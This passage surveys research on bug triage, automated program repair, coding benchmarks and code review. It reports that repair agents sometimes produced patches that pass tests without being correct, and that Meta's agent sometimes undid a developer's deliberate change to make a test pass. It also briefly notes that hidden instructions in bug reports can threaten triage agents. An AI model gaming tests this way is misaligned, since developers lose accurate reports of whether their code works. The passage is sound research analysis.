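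A developer who is wrongly assigned a report passes it to another. *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann, 2009) studied 445,000 reports from Eclipse and Mozilla. Among fixed and verified bugs, 44 percent in Eclipse and 37 percent in Mozilla had gone to more than one developer. Each handover typically took weeks. Some handovers were mistakes, but others brought in somebody with knowledge the first developer lacked.

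The researchers used this history to predict who would eventually fix a bug. Suppose Ann passes a report to Ben, Ben passes it to Carla, and Carla passes it to Dan, who fixes it. Their method ignores the intermediate handoffs and records that Ann, Ben and Carla each passed on a bug that Dan fixed. If Dan has fixed two of the three bugs that Carla passed on and Eve has fixed the third, the method gives Dan a 67 percent probability of fixing the next bug Carla passes on.

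They combined these probabilities with a text classifier like the one from 2006. After each name the classifier suggested, they inserted the colleague most likely to end up with that person's bugs. For Mozilla, the share of bugs whose fixer was among the first two names rose from 33 to 56 percent with the simpler of two classifiers. For Eclipse, it rose only from 43.7 to 44.7 percent.

The method could also shorten long chains, in one case from nine steps to an average of 2.5. But it gave little benefit for short chains or even made them slightly longer, and about 85 percent of the bugs in both projects had gone to only one or two developers. Between 30 and 40 percent of the searches failed because the history did not link the starting developer to the fixer.

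TianoForge's result looks much stronger by comparison. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it picked the developer who had actually received the report in 97 percent of 37 cases. The next best model reached 88 percent.

The test was easier than real triage, however. The prompt included hints the researchers had written about who handles what, some as narrow as sending one kind of build error in the cryptography code to a named developer. Such hints are legitimate and would help a new triager, but they may fit these 37 reports better than future ones. The prompt also included the other 36 reports with their correct answers, even reports filed later, which a triager working at the time could not have seen.

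Siavash and colleagues also report that TianoForge cut average triage time from almost 11 days to about seven minutes, a reduction of 99.95 percent. The 11 days are the average wait between filing and first assignment, and probably nobody was looking at the report for most of that time. The seven minutes are the total computing time for all 37 reports, about 11 seconds each.

Immediate assignment would remove the wait for a triager, but the report would still have to wait if the developer was busy for the next two weeks. The full run also contained no known invalid reports or duplicates, so it couldn't test whether the first two steps would catch any.

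### Learning from flawed records

A model trained on old triage decisions also learns from people's mistakes and from choices they made for reasons unrelated to the bug. In *Bug Tossing Graphs*, a 2009 Eclipse mailing-list thread, the developer Martin Oberhuber told researchers studying bug handovers that some developers on their charts had retired and might have given away all their bugs on one day. In the data, this would look like a close working relationship.

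Herzig and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect the number of bug reports linked to each file of code, a count often used to find the most troublesome files. On average, 39 percent of the files with at least one supposed bug had none after the labels were corrected. A model trained on the original labels would partly be predicting where developers had added features.

The Windows findings suggest how social bias could enter automated ranking. Suppose a company trains a model to rank new reports by how likely they are to be fixed. If reports from well-known employees were fixed more often in the past, the model will rank their new reports higher. Developers then work from the top of the list, so those employees' reports are fixed even more often in the next set of training data. Such a system would rank the report about the frozen login page low, because the customer who filed it is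 new and has no reputation.

Removing the reporter's name from the data would only partly help. Regular contributors use the project's vocabulary and attach the right files, so a model can often identify them from their reports. The company can't remove all of these signs, because a clear report with the right files is more useful.

A reasonable technical choice can also introduce bias. Anvik and colleagues left out developers who had resolved fewer than nine bugs in the previous three months because the classifier had too little data about them. Their program could therefore never suggest a newcomer, and a project that followed its suggestions would give newcomers few chances to resolve enough bugs to be included.

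The usual accuracy test compares the model's answers with people's past decisions, so a model that repeats their bias scores higher than one that corrects it. Language models given a few old cases in the prompt have the same problem on a smaller scale. To test for bias, a project instead needs some reports that people have judged again without seeing the reporter's name or the original decision.

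### Real bugs that a filter closes

Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, and 100 describe real bugs. A filter keeps 90 percent of the real reports and 10 percent of the 900 false ones. The maintainers now see 180 reports, and half of them are real, up from a tenth. The filter silently closes the other 820, including 10 that describe real bugs.

The maintainers would probably be delighted. They would soon discover the 90 false reports that got through, because somebody would try and fail to reproduce each one. These attempts would waste time, but they would also show the maintainers how often the filter accepts a false report.

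The 10 real bugs produce no such evidence because nobody works on closed reports. The maintainers can see that half the reports they receive are real, but not that they have lost a tenth of the real bugs, because they don't know there were 100 to begin with.

Sometimes another user reports the same bug, which gives the project a second chance to catch it. But the filter may well wrongly reject the new report too, or a duplicate checker may attach it to the closed one. If the project later retrains the filter on its own decisions, the wrongly rejected reports become training examples of invalid reports.

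Letting reporters appeal would recover some of the valid reports that a filter wrongly closes. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2012) used Windows records to study when people reopen bug reports, and a project could study its filter's closures in the same way. If reporters win many of their appeals, the filter is too strict.

A low number of appeals is much less informative. The customer with the frozen login page may buy from another shop instead of appealing. Experienced reporters know how to reopen a report, and people hoping for a bounty have a reason to argue even when they are wrong. Appeals therefore favor some of the same people the old triage decisions favored.

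A sampled audit can find wrongly closed reports even when nobody complains. Staff pick reports at random from those the filter closed and investigate them as if it had let them through. This includes trying to reproduce the failure, because just rereading the text could repeat the filter's mistake.

The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, 1.2 percent of the closed reports are real. A random sample of 100 would contain about one real bug on average, but 27 percent of the time it would contain none. With 200 reports, the chance of finding none falls to about 6 percent. At five minutes each, 200 reports would take almost 17 hours, and properly trying to reproduce the bugs would take longer. A small project could spread this work over several months and combine the results.

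An audit could also show whose bugs the filter misses. If most of the real bugs among the closed reports came from first-time reporters, the maintainers could read such reports themselves for a while. Each sample turns up only one or two real bugs, so they would need many samples to see a pattern.

The filter would do less damage if it could recommend closing a report but not close it, and if it gave a reason that the reporter could answer. This limit also makes sense for security, because a triage agent reads text from strangers, who can hide instructions in it, and so should have few permissions.

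## Generating a patch and testing it

Automated repair tools have mostly worked by trial and error. They look for lines that may contain the fault, edit them, run the project's tests, and keep the edit if every test passes. Researchers call this generate-and-validate repair. Coding agents choose their edits far more sensibly than the early tools did, but many still stop once the tests pass.

### How a wrong patch passes every test

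Suppose the online shop shows the average customer rating next to each product and calculates it with this Python function:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

A new product has no ratings yet, so the function divides by zero and the product page crashes. The developers want the function to return `None` in that case, so that the page simply shows no rating. They have two tests:

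```python
assert average_rating([4, 5]) == 4.5
assert average_rating([]) is None
```

The first test passes and the second fails. A repair tool starts with localization, which is trivial here because the function has only one line to suspect. In a larger program, the tool records which lines each test runs and looks for lines that failing tests run and passing tests mostly don't. A common formula, Ochiai, divides the number of failing tests that run a line by √(F × N), where F is the total number of failing tests and N is the number of all tests, passing or failing, that run the line. If only one test fails, a line that only that test runs scores 1. A line that eight passing tests also run scores 1/√9, about 0.33.

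The tool then tries edits to the suspicious line, perhaps in this order:

| Edit | Test with ratings 4 and 5 | Test with no ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Always return `None` | Fails | Passes |
| Return 0 if there are no ratings | Passes | Fails |
| Return `None` if there are fewer than two ratings | Passes | Passes |

The tool stops at the third edit and reports a repair. The crash is gone, but a product with exactly one rating, which displayed correctly before the patch, now shows none. The correct edit, which returns `None` only for an empty list, would also have passed. Neither test uses a list with exactly one rating, so the tool keeps whichever patch it tries first. In a real program, a wrong patch is usually even more likely, because many wrong edits can pass a given set of tests and only a few right ones exist.

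### GenProg's 55 repairs

In 2012 Claire Le Goues and colleagues tested a repair tool called GenProg on 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs. They reported that it repaired 55, at an average cost of about $8 each in rented computing time.

GenProg imitated biological evolution. It made many slightly different copies of the faulty program by deleting statements or inserting statements from elsewhere in the same program. It was designed to reuse the program's own code on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place had probably written it correctly in another. Copies that passed more tests were more likely to survive and exchange edits with other survivors, until one copy passed every test or time ran out.

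Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined GenProg's patches and found that only 18 of the 55 bugs had a patch that gave the right output on the tests it was supposed to pass. Some of the scripts that ran the tests checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error, so a program that quit before doing any work could pass. Better scripts would solve that problem, but they would not catch every wrong patch. When Qi and colleagues read the patches, they found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs, so the patches for most of the 18 bugs were wrong even though they passed working tests.

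Nearly all the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and no test checks what it is supposed to do, removing it stops the crash without failing a test. Some of the patches also opened security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, to show how little the rest of GenProg's machinery contributed. Kali found at least as many plausible patches as GenProg, and at least as many correct ones.

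Also in 2015, Edward Smith and colleagues measured the problem on small programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the assignment and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. The researchers gave GenProg and a similar tool one set, then tested the resulting patches on the other.

A patch overfits if it passes the tests used to generate it but fails others, and the repair tools often produced such patches. Their patches were unlikely to raise the share of a second set of tests that a program passed. If the program had already passed most tests, a patch was as likely to break a test as to fix one. Patches were better when the tests used to generate them exercised more of the program.

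The students' own repairs also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than these beginners. Anyone who stops editing once the tests pass runs the same risk. Experienced developers probably avoid much of it because they also think about why the program failed, which GenProg could not do.

### Repair tools at Facebook, Google and Meta

In 2018, Facebook announced SapFix, one of the first large deployments of automatic repair. Another Facebook tool ran the company's Android apps to look for crashes and sent the ones it found to SapFix. SapFix could undo the recent change that seemed responsible, apply a standard fix such as a check for a missing value, or try small edits. It then checked that the app still compiled, the crash had stopped and no new crash had appeared.

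Crashes suit this approach because a tool can detect them without information about what the app is supposed to do. Without that information, though, it can't detect when a patch stops a crash by disabling something useful. Facebook therefore sent the patches to engineers, usually whoever had written the suspect change, and merged only those they approved.

By early 2025 the company, now named Meta, had an agent doing this kind of work. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from a test that has begun to fail in code already merged. Like Google's test-writing agent, it takes one action at a time and reads the result before choosing the next. It has 15 actions to choose from. On 123 past failures, the agent solved 28.5 percent in one attempt without feedback on its edits, and 42.3 percent when it saw the results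 of the tests and of static analysis, which checks code without running it.

Google's agent, Passerine, works in much the same way. The table separates the stages at which each company counted patches.

| Stage | Google's Passerine | Meta's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a patch | – | 86% of attempts on 123 past failures |
| Passed the tests | 73 of 100 machine-reported bugs; 20 of 78 human-reported bugs | 42% of the same 123 failures |
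| People judged it correct or acceptable | 43 of the 100; 14 of the 78 | 57 of 244 patches, a separate sample |
| Merged | None, because people had already fixed these bugs | 405 of 1,589 patches sent to engineers |

Google counted a bug as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded, while Meta's 42 percent is for a single attempt, so the columns don't show which agent was better.

Agents sometimes pass the tests without fixing the bug. The agent Passerine produced patches that passed the tests for 93 bugs, but for 36 of them (39 percent), none of those patches was correct. Rondon and colleagues compared the patches with the developers' fixes by hand and accepted only those that behaved the same way, so they may have rejected a few good alternatives. Passerine ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

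The gap between passing the tests and being correct was largest for bugs in tests that depend on the order in which they run. Each bug report listed one failing order, and a patch passed if that order now worked, even if others still failed. Passerine wrote a patch that passed this check for 34 of 50 such bugs, but a correct patch for only 12. Rondon and colleagues suggest that trying more orders would have filtered out some of the incorrect patches.

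The agent had trouble finding the right code to edit for human-reported bugs. Among its attempts that failed the tests, it edited the correct file in only 3.5 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for machine-reported bugs. It spent its early steps on human-reported bugs searching, whereas a machine report let it start by running a test.

At Meta, a patch reached an engineer only if it fixed the failing test, passed a second language model's evaluation, and passed continuous integration. From February to April 2025, 1,589 patches met all three conditions. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, about a quarter of the 1,589.

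That quarter does not measure correctness. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 concerned failures that somebody had already fixed or tests that were flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random. A correct patch for such a test could still be useless. But engineers sometimes merged a partial fix because it was better than what they had.

Some comments pointed out that the agent had undone a developer's deliberate change to make a test pass. When a developer changes how a feature works, an old test may fail because it still expects the earlier behavior, and the test should be updated. The agent sometimes reversed the change instead, which removed the improvement. This was a more sophisticated version of the problem with GenProg, whose patches could pass the tests without being correct. Meta added a check for patches that closely resembled a reversal of the original change, and it let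 the agent edit some tests.

### Patches that pass and maintainers refuse

Researchers usually compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. One of the most widely used has been SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of a real GitHub issue and the code as it was before the fix. Its patch must then pass two groups of hidden tests, one that fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and one that already passes and should keep passing.

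*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers would not accept. In the study METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers judged 296 AI patches for three of the benchmark's projects. Two maintained scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and the others maintained Sphinx, a documentation generator, and pytest, a testing tool.

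The 296 patches came from five models that had each attempted the same 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The researchers included the failed patches to see whether good patches were failing the tests. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub without knowing who or what had written it, and either accepted it or requested changes.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the same projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these. Reviewers disagree about style, and standards change, so even good patches are sometimes rejected. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 percent of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50 percent.

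On average, the models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the tasks, and the maintainers would have merged patches for about 21 percent. The maintainers accepted roughly 37 percent of the AI patches that passed, a little over half the rate for human patches. After the adjustment, the average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' decisions was 24 percentage points.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, of 95 | How the maintainers' refusals differed |
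|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The earliest model in the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | More passing patches that didn't solve the issue |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | More patches whose only problem was code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Code quality clearly weaker than the Anthropic models' |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | Mainly an improvement in code quality |

The maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something else. The rest had poor code quality, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons make a patch incorrect in the sense used here. A patch with poor code quality may work correctly but make the program harder to maintain, so the refusal rate overstates how often passing patches were wrong.

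The comparison with human patches is uneven. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. A maintainer might also have recognized a patch that the project had merged years before. Both factors favor the human patches. But the researchers told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which probably helped the AI patches. The maintainers also had no continuous integration results to consult, because it no longer worked on such old versions of the code.

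The 68 percent comes from only 47 human patches, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction. The finding that maintainers' acceptance improved more slowly than test scores is even less certain, and it largely disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, so these rates are probably too low for the agents people use now. Whatever the exact rates, a team that reads a test score as the share of patches it could merge will expect too much.

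The maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a failing patch for only one of them, which suggests that the tests rarely rejected acceptable patches. As the models improved, though, the tasks they still failed increasingly turned out to have faulty tests.

### Benchmarks with faulty tests

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, a model without such knowledge could score at most about 84 percent.

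The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task for the code checker Pylint, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`. The issue didn't mention that name, so a solution that gave the function any other name failed before the tests ran. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. A task for the mathematics library SymPy described one fault in a function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

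OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, because the projects are public and AI companies train their models on public code. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 could reproduce the exact condition that a human developer had added to Django. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of fixes word for word.

These two flaws made each other worse. Tests for another Django task required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't requested in the issue. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of Django. A model that remembered the official fix could therefore pass a test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail.

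OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Many again had tests that were too strict, but human reviewers found that for 9.4 percent of the tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A review in which AI agents did most of the investigation put that figure at 4.1 percent, possibly because the agents had more trouble noticing a missing test than a bad one.

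FrontierCode, from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, is meant to grade patches more as a maintainer would. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Lu and colleagues, each task has blocking criteria, for faults that would make a maintainer reject the patch, and other criteria that only affect the score. A patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero.

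Some of FrontierCode's criteria cover more than how the code behaves. One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to the new place and the rest to the old one. FrontierCode counts this as a blocking fault. Maintainers in a hurry might accept it, so a score depends partly on how demanding the maintainers are.

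FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026 with larger tasks and 43 percent more blocking criteria. Some criteria check whether an agent fixed every instance of a bug, including any in a neighboring part of the program that the prompt didn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). They had scored 54.6 and 53.3 percent on the previous version. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2.

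These scores don't measure the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, because a patch that clears every blocking criterion still loses points for smaller faults. The share that clears every blocking criterion must therefore be at least as high as the score. For Fable 5.2, that share is about half or more, on tasks that Cognition chose to be difficult.

The human patches had flaws too. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, often because reviewers noticed an edge case that the original missed. In one case, an agent checking the tasks found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project.

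### Making the tests harder to satisfy by accident

The simplest improvement is to hide some tests from the agent. A hidden test with a single rating would reject the bad patch for the shop's `average_rating` function, and the agent couldn't write a special case for it. Rondon and colleagues credit hidden tests for the fairly small gap between passing and correct patches on human-reported bugs, where Passerine wrote a correct patch for 14 of the 20 bugs whose tests it passed. The evidence is thin, though, because the share was higher for memory errors and similar faults, at 31 of 39, even though the agent could run the relevant test itself.

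If an agent learns which hidden test its patch failed and tries again, after enough rounds it is fitting the patch to that test as well. On a benchmark, it might instead find the original fix online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark gives zero to any run that it flags for looking up a solution. Looking up a fix is less of a concern when a company is fixing a new bug in its own code, because no solution exists yet.

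A test is less likely to expose a mistake in a patch when the same agent wrote both. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) has a separate category for patches that pass the agent's own test but fail the task. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks a rating needs at least two customers will build that assumption into both the patch and the test. A second author might make a different mistake, and then the patch would fail the test and the team would know to investigate. Two agents built on the same model are more likely to make the same mistake than an agent and the customer who reported the bug.

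In FrontierCode, any test that an agent submits with its patch has to fail on the original code, as a reproduction test should. This requirement wouldn't catch the two-customer mistake, because a test that expects `None` for a single rating also fails on the original code.

In FrontierCode, the person who writes a task also tests its grading. They try to get a wrong solution accepted, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then write an unusual but valid solution to see whether the grading wrongly rejects it. A software team could test its own tests this way before giving a bug to an agent. For the rating function, someone trying to cheat would probably think of a one-item list within a minute.

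In a property check, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates hundreds of inputs to look for an exception, so the developer doesn't have to think of each one. For example, the average of one or more ratings must lie between the lowest and the highest. The bad patch breaks this rule whenever there is only one rating. But a function that always returned the lowest rating would satisfy it, so a property check can miss a bug if its rules are too weak.

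When the bug is a crash, the rule can come from the old program. The patched version should give the same result wherever the old one worked. A tool can run both versions on thousands of random lists and report any difference, without needing a definition of an average. The bad patch would fail almost immediately, because the old function handled a single rating correctly. The method is less convenient when the old program gave wrong answers without crashing, because somebody then has to decide which differences are intended.

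The strongest check is a formal proof, in which a computer verifies that the code meets a precise specification for every possible input. These proofs used to take so much expert labor that few teams outside fields like aviation and cryptography considered them. AI models are quickly reducing that labor. Anthropic says its newest models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

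A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Suppose a specification for sorting a list says only that the result must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list is in order. The specification also has to say that the result must contain the same items as the original list.

Sorting and many file formats and encryption routines are easy to specify completely, but most of an online shop is not. A specification for the login page might require only a response within ten seconds, and the time-limit patch would provably meet it.

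## What human code reviewers catch

A person who reads the time-limit patch may notice that the customer still can't log in. Projects have long relied on code review to catch mistakes like this one, which tests can miss. Researchers have tried since the 1970s to measure how often reviewers succeed, which is hard because nobody knows how many faults a piece of code contains. Until recently, they studied people reading code that other people had written.

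### Inspections with four roles

In the 1970s, IBM inspected programs in scheduled meetings. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a team of about four people: the program's designer, its coder, its tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who led the team.

Each member first studied the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. The team then met, and a reader, usually the coder, went through the work aloud, covering every branch of the logic. The others interrupted when they saw an error. The moderator noted it and moved on, because the meeting was for finding errors, not fixing them. The team covered about 150 lines an hour and stopped after two hours, because people tended to find fewer errors after that. The moderator wrote a report within a day and later checked that the coder had fixed everything in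 it. If the fixes changed more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

At those rates, each person would spend 2.4 hours studying 300 lines of code and 2 hours discussing them. For a team of four, that is almost 18 hours of work before any fixes.

Inspection also seems to have worked. At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements in 1975. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing, which tests small parts of a program separately, found another 8 per thousand, and nobody found any in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The inspections caught 82 percent of the known errors. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 Aetna had estimated using software. In one case from IBM's own systems programming, inspections caught about two thirds of the errors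 reported during development.

Both figures probably overstate the share of errors that inspection catches, because the total leaves out errors that nobody ever found. They also combine design and code inspections, and Fagan notes that each on its own caught less than two thirds of the errors in the IBM case. IBM was reporting on its own method, and it warned that the results might not apply elsewhere.

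### What lightweight review gave up

Most projects now review code without a meeting. At Google, the author of a patch for the Chrome browser invited reviewers, who read it when they had time. They commented and the author revised the patch until a reviewer wrote "lgtm", for "looks good to me".

| | Formal inspection | Lightweight review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A team with assigned roles, led by a trained moderator | Usually one or a few people, often chosen by the author |
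| Preparation | Scheduled, with checklists of common errors | Up to each reviewer |
| Reading | Aloud, covering every branch | Alone, usually looking only at the changed lines and whatever else seems relevant |
| Pace | About 150 lines an hour | Up to each reviewer |
| Fixes | The moderator confirms each one | Reviewers look at the new version |

Traditional inspections also wasted time. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), cite a finding that scheduling problems took up 20 percent of an inspection's duration. Few companies would assemble four people for a ten-line fix. Lightweight review made it practical to look at every change, because one colleague can read a fix that size the same afternoon.

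The drawback was that nobody had to prepare, and nobody attended specifically to think about how the code might fail. The author also gained some influence over who reviewed the patch. An author in a hurry can pick a colleague who approves things quickly, which would have been harder with a moderator from another project.

### What reviewers write about

Bacchelli and Bird studied lightweight review at Microsoft. They watched 17 employees review code and interviewed them, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 comments from 200 review discussions.

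Finding defects was the most common reason for doing reviews. About 44 percent of the programmers and 44 percent of the managers ranked it first. But only 78 of the comments, or 14 percent, concerned defects. Twice as many suggested improvements that wouldn't affect whether the code worked, such as deleting unused lines or making a passage easier to read. Of the comments about defects, 65 pointed out logical errors, mostly simple ones such as a wrong condition, and 5 concerned security.

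The 14 percent is the share of review comments that concern defects, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of defects that reviewers catch. If a patch contains one bug and a reviewer points it out along with six style suggestions, only one comment in seven concerns a defect, even though the reviewer caught the only bug.

In interviews, some employees complained that reviewers looked only for easy errors, and a senior developer had seen several reviews where someone commented on the formatting but missed a security problem. Others admitted that they checked only for obvious bugs when they didn't know the code.

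Reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. In the survey, programmers said finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Ninety-one percent said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 percent said people who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. This is a problem for independent review because the person who understands a piece of code best is often the one who just changed it.

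Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied reviews that still included a meeting. Mäntylä sat in on nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software, where the reviewers reported 388 defects. He also collected the records of 23 reviews by groups of students, who reported 371. A defect was anything the reviewers agreed made the code worse, even if the program ran correctly.

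Excluding false alarms, 77 percent of the company's findings and 85 percent of the students' concerned how easy the code was to understand or change. Typical examples were an uninformative name, a missing comment, or a function in the wrong part of the program. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar 75 to 25 ratio for more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two open-source projects.

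One reason for the ratio is that the programmers had already tested their code, which removed some of the bugs that a reviewer could have found. Testing doesn't detect confusing names, so those all remained. Even so, about 20 percent of the 388 findings, or roughly 78, were faults that could have made the company's software fail. That is almost nine per review. The reviews were large, covering up to 5,000 lines, but this is still a useful result for a meeting that usually lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

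The other findings have value too. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared programs with the same functions but different internal structure. Fixing errors took 28 percent longer in the worse-structured program in one experiment and 36 percent longer in the other. This difference matters to a company that will maintain a program for ten years, though improving the structure doesn't fix the failures customers face today.

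### Reviewed code and later bugs

If review catches bugs, the parts of a program that are reviewed more should have fewer bugs after release. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested this on two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, which process images. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the bugs that developers fixed in the six months after release.

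They used statistical models to adjust for other likely causes of bugs, including a component's size, its earlier bugs and its number of occasional contributors. Components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to have fewer bugs, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. The raw counts, without those adjustments, are just as mixed:

| Release | Later bugs where people had reviewed every change | Later bugs in the other components |
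|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 components (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

The counts show that a component can pass every review and still have bugs. In Qt 5.0, 87 percent of the components with later bugs had complete review coverage. The counts are not evidence that review made ITK worse, because the project reviewed 344 of its 352 changes. Many of the 93 other components had therefore probably not changed and had little opportunity to acquire new bugs.

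The researchers then looked only at components with complete coverage and asked how seriously people had reviewed them. VTK had too few such components to include. In all three remaining releases, components had more later bugs if reviewers had approved a larger share of the changes without discussion. Approval by the author alone was significantly linked to later bugs only in Qt 5.0, and approval at more than 200 lines an hour only in Qt 5.1.

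The researchers' model predicted five additional bugs in an otherwise typical Qt 5.0 component if at least 84 percent of its changes were approved only by the people who wrote them. The researchers rounded every fraction up, however, so the prediction may have been only a little over four.

Even the general finding looks doubtful. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with the same Qt data and added data from Chrome. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other measures the model included. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. McIntosh, whom the team consulted, agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional measures did.

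They also used a Bayesian network, a model of how several measures depend on one another, and found no direct link between review and later bugs. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many bugs, and such files continue to have more. The lack of discussion might therefore be a sign of buggy code rather than a cause of the bugs.

These results don't show that review is useless. Chrome requires a review for every change, and Qt's developers reviewed almost all of theirs, so there was little unreviewed code for comparison. Reviewers may also discuss risky changes for longer, which would make careful review look harmful. A fair test would randomly assign similar patches to careful or hurried review and count the faults that got through, but few companies would agree to ship patches that had deliberately been given a hurried review.

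### Reading speed and attention

A larger set of reviews comes from the network equipment company Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and fewer when they read faster. The article recommends these limits:

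- at most 200 lines in one review if possible, and never more than 400
- at most 400 to 500 lines an hour, although its summary gives 300 to 500
- at most 60 to 90 minutes at a time

Above 1,000 lines an hour, it suggests, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

The developers used a review tool from Smart Bear Software, and Smart Bear analyzed the data. Jason Cohen, the company's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that it was a study of lightweight review "using our tool". One conclusion was that lightweight reviews are effective and efficient. Smart Bear had a commercial interest in that result because it sells software for such reviews. The article omits the statistical methods and refers readers to a book for the details.

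The measure is also ambiguous, because defects found per thousand lines can fall when reviewers miss more of them or when there are fewer to find. A patch that renames a function in 80 files is long, easy to read and unlikely to contain many bugs. Someone could review it quickly and well, and the result would still count as evidence against reviewing long patches quickly. The time limit partly follows from the limits on size and speed, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour.

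The general advice is still sensible. IBM's inspection teams also tired after a couple of hours, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which larger changes received a smaller proportion of useful comments. But the exact numbers are rules of thumb, and the sources disagree about the right speed. A 400-line patch would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at IBM's pace, 2 hours at the limit used in the Qt study, and between 48 and 80 minutes at the pace in Smart Bear's summary.

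In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewers through the patch, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have checked only that the code did what the notes described, without asking whether it should. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favored the first explanation, because many reviewers had argued with the notes or considered effects elsewhere in the program. This shows that those reviewers were thinking for themselves, but they might still have found more defects without the notes.

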